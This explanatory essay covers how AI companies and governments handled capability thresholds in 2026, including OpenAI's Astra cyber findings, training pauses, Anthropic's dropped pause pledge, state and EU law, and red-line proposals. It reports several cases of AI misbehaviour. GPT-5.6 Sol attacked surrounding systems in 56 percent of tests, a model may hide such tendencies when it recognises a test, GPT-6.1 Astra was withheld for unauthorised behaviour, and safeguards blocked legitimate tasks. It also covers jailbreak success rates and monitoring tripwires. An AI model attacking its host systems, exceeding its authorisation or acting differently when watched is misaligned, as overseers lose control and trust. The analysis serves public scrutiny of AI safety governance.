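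On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it announced this the next day. In later tests, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

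In tests led by experts, Astra also attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can break into some of the best-protected software in the world, but weaker evidence that it can break into "many" critical systems, because the published examples cover only one browser, one operating system and one browser component. OpenAI still applied the stricter label, despite having a commercial reason not to. It may have unpublished evidence, or it may have chosen the more cautious reading of its own definition.

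OpenAI judged that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to release. In a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). OpenAI therefore also uses filters, watches for suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them.

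The company also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none. That is encouraging, although a model that recognised the opportunity as a test would get the same score.

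Most users got a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking work. OpenAI first gave the full abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also block everyone else's legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

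### Did OpenAI do what it had promised?

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promised that if a model reached Critical, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework only on 18 August, 11 days after it had said that Astra might be at Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dates from 2023. The April 2025 version still seems to be the latest.

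Development did not fully halt either. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. On 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluation was running under the new controls, while much other work remained paused. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, four days before it declared that Astra had met the threshold.

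OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It had promised a halt for models that had reached Critical, and until 1 September it had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. The halt was also supposed to last only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and the company announced stricter controls on the first day. By the time it declared that Astra had reached Critical, it thought the safeguards were good enough.

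This defence is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI had treated its High thresholds. It applied all the required safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had reached High, and the same approach would have required a halt on 7 August. According to OpenAI's own account, staff defined the new security requirements over the following weeks, so the controls were not complete on the first day. OpenAI has not published a Critical standard that others could use to check those controls.

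On balance, OpenAI kept the part of its promise about release and loosened the part about development. The framework allowed this. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. No outsider takes part in the decision. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this process, in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

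### Why training stopped in 2026

Thresholds played a smaller part in the year's biggest interruptions than one might expect.

| Time | Company | What stopped | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A directive from the US government |
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical level |
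| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work after further incidents |
| From late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.)

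Astra's capabilities contributed to the summer pause, but OpenAI began stopping work straight after it learned of the break-in, before it had the Astra results. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman explains that the company had always said it would act if capabilities seemed to be outpacing safety.

OpenAI placed restrictions on the release of a model that had reached Critical, its highest level for hacking ability. Soon afterwards, it shelved that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the successor behaved. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. On 18 November OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back until it could meet its safety standards. Evidence about the model's tendencies prevented its release, whereas the framework's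 thresholds for the three areas it tracks all concern capability.

OpenAI has since created something like a tripwire for behaviour. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a serious security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Even a system much slower than intended would be much faster than the eight days OpenAI took in July.

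OpenAI also wants to examine models earlier. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document a training run's safety before continuing with it. Ideally they would write a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-backed argument used in aviation and nuclear power to show that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI admits that its own documents do not yet meet that standard. By November it was training its most capable models without live internet access and requiring a review before each new stage.

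In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed course in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow down so that work on preventing harm could catch up.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with the results by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few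 months.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to develop more capable ones. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company has moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

A software blogger doubts that any of this matters much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The company had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The blogger reasonably accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends, and no published threshold determines that decision.

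### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In a policy introduced in 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training any model that reached certain thresholds unless it was sure it could keep the model safe. It removed this commitment in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company will no longer pause if it believes it does not lead its competitors.

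In explaining the change, the company wrote that governments had begun to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, and that federal rules had not appeared. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member described the new policy as more flexible.

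A serious argument for this is that a pledge to stop protects the public only if enough rivals make the same pledge or the company is far enough ahead to have time to spare. Suppose two companies are equally close to building a dangerous model and only one has promised to stop. If it stops, the other builds the model anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the careful company loses its influence over the rest of the industry.

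However, the argument leaves out that under the old pledge everyone knew in advance what Anthropic would do, so employees, rivals and governments could hold the company to it. Under the new policy, Anthropic first has to judge whether it is ahead, and it can usually find some test on which a rival leads. When the leading companies are a few months apart, the condition for a pause may seldom be met.

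### Did nine of 12 companies move their lines?

A picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, published in the autumn, states that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". The caption gives no source.

The phrase about goalposts matches a July finding from the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation of AI, grades the leading companies. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the index's evaluators wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. The caption's claim may have come from the index, but the finding covers only four companies, and nine could simply be the number of companies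 that had thresholds at all. Until someone lists the nine and what each changed, it is safer to repeat only the claim about four.

Even four companies would include most of the leading developers, so it matters why they changed their policies. One explanation is that they moved their thresholds when respecting them would have put them at a competitive disadvantage. Another is that people set the early thresholds largely by guesswork and have corrected them as they learned more.

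Some changes were clearly corrections. In 2025 OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework because they had played no part in its decisions. Its rules had concentrated on releasing models, but it made the rules for internal work stricter because the Hugging Face break-in showed that a model could do damage before release. OpenAI has also separated the ability to improve AI from the ability to act alone for long periods, because they pose different dangers and require different tests.

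Companies have tightened much of their daily practice, though, such as monitoring and isolating models, while loosening the commitments that could burden them most. If they were only correcting mistakes, one would expect some promises to pause to have become stricter too. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and narrowed its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival released a comparable model without them. Google DeepMind is an exception in that it added a threshold for manipulation.

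Anthropic's change in February is the clearest case of competition leading a company to loosen a commitment, because the company gave competition as a reason. It did not claim to have learned that pausing was unnecessary. The narrower weapons threshold is harder to classify because the new version is also easier to test. OpenAI's rewrite could turn out to reflect either competition or better knowledge. It began just as a model reached the top level, when a company has the strongest motive to move a threshold and also knows most about where it should be.

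Companies' behavior after a change provides some further evidence. Tech Trenches mentions a post in which Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If so, the company continued to make sacrifices after it stopped promising to, which counts against the most cynical explanation. But outsiders can no longer predict when Anthropic will make them.

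### What the law requires at a threshold

California's SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and the measures they will take. If they make an important change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

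The developer still chooses the thresholds. It can also keep its most demanding promises out of the document covered by the law. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, but its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold is in the separate *Preparedness Framework*. California may therefore have no way to enforce that promise. Even where the state can act, a $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

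New York nearly banned developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act included this ban, but the governor negotiated a version without it that was closer to California's law. From January 2027, the act will require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to set levels of risk in advance and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can question them. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the underlying law. It can require a developer to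 restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

These European powers are the closest the public rules come to a threshold with an outside enforcer. Their main weakness is timing. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but that does nothing about an accident during training in California, before the model is released.

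### Red lines without a treaty

Some scientists want limits that no safeguard would make it permissible to cross. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
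- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Judging by OpenAI's own findings, Astra has very probably crossed the Beijing group's red line on cyberattacks. The group would forbid the ability itself, whereas OpenAI treated it as a trigger for safeguards and released the model once it was satisfied with them. Supporters of the red line would object that safeguards can fail and that the weights can be stolen, while supporters of the release would reply that defenders need such a model to find flaws before attackers with a similar one do. Both dangers are real, and the choice depends largely on how soon attackers would get an equivalent model anyway.

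More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines when it was launched at the UN in September 2025. The call asked governments to agree on international red lines, with ways of enforcing them, by the end of 2026. With a month left, governments had not agreed on any. The campaign had deliberately let governments choose the exact lines, which made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest part of the negotiation.

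The closest thing governments produced in those months was the Paris Call on AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), relaying an announcement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the signatories. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to the principle that everyone involved is accountable, and to sharing information and early warnings.

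According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency announced that developers would provide ways to interrupt their models, and that evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control. The announcement included no timetable or penalties. The Canadian list did not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI. A promise that a model can be interrupted is useful, but it isn't a red line, because it doesn't specify what would oblige anyone to interrupt the model.

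### Who can make a company stop?

SecurityWeek reports that in June 2026 a US government directive forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models, offline. Anthropic thought the government's security concern did not justify the step. It has since released newer versions of both models.

The government did this quickly and, as far as is publicly known, without referring to any of the thresholds that companies and states had written down. That is a weakness even for people who welcome the result. A company can't prepare for a limit it doesn't know about, and the public can't tell whether officials acted because of a danger or because of the White House's quarrel with Anthropic. The public also can't be sure that the government would act against a more dangerous model from a company it likes.

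Both leading companies have now proposed public limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a model build its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a quarter as long, but it already applies to research in which people take part.

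Altman and Greg Brockman proposed their common limits on superintelligence on the same day. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that the first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This is sensible after the events of July, but the proposal has two large gaps. It doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits, and outsiders can't verify the perplexity scores OpenAI has published. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

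Amodei's proposal is stronger because it specifies who could refuse to approve a model. Critics think it is still too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei assumes, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. If it can't, a regulator who asks for better safeguards at each threshold will approve a series of models that nobody can control.

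The forecaster Eli Lifland doubts that a national law could provide enough time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, but the United States' lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

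Their disagreement is mostly about how long safety research will take. If a few extra months at each threshold are enough, the US government could require American companies by law to wait that long without losing the lead. If the research takes years, a regulator in one country can't secure enough time, and no existing body has the authority to stop developers in both countries.
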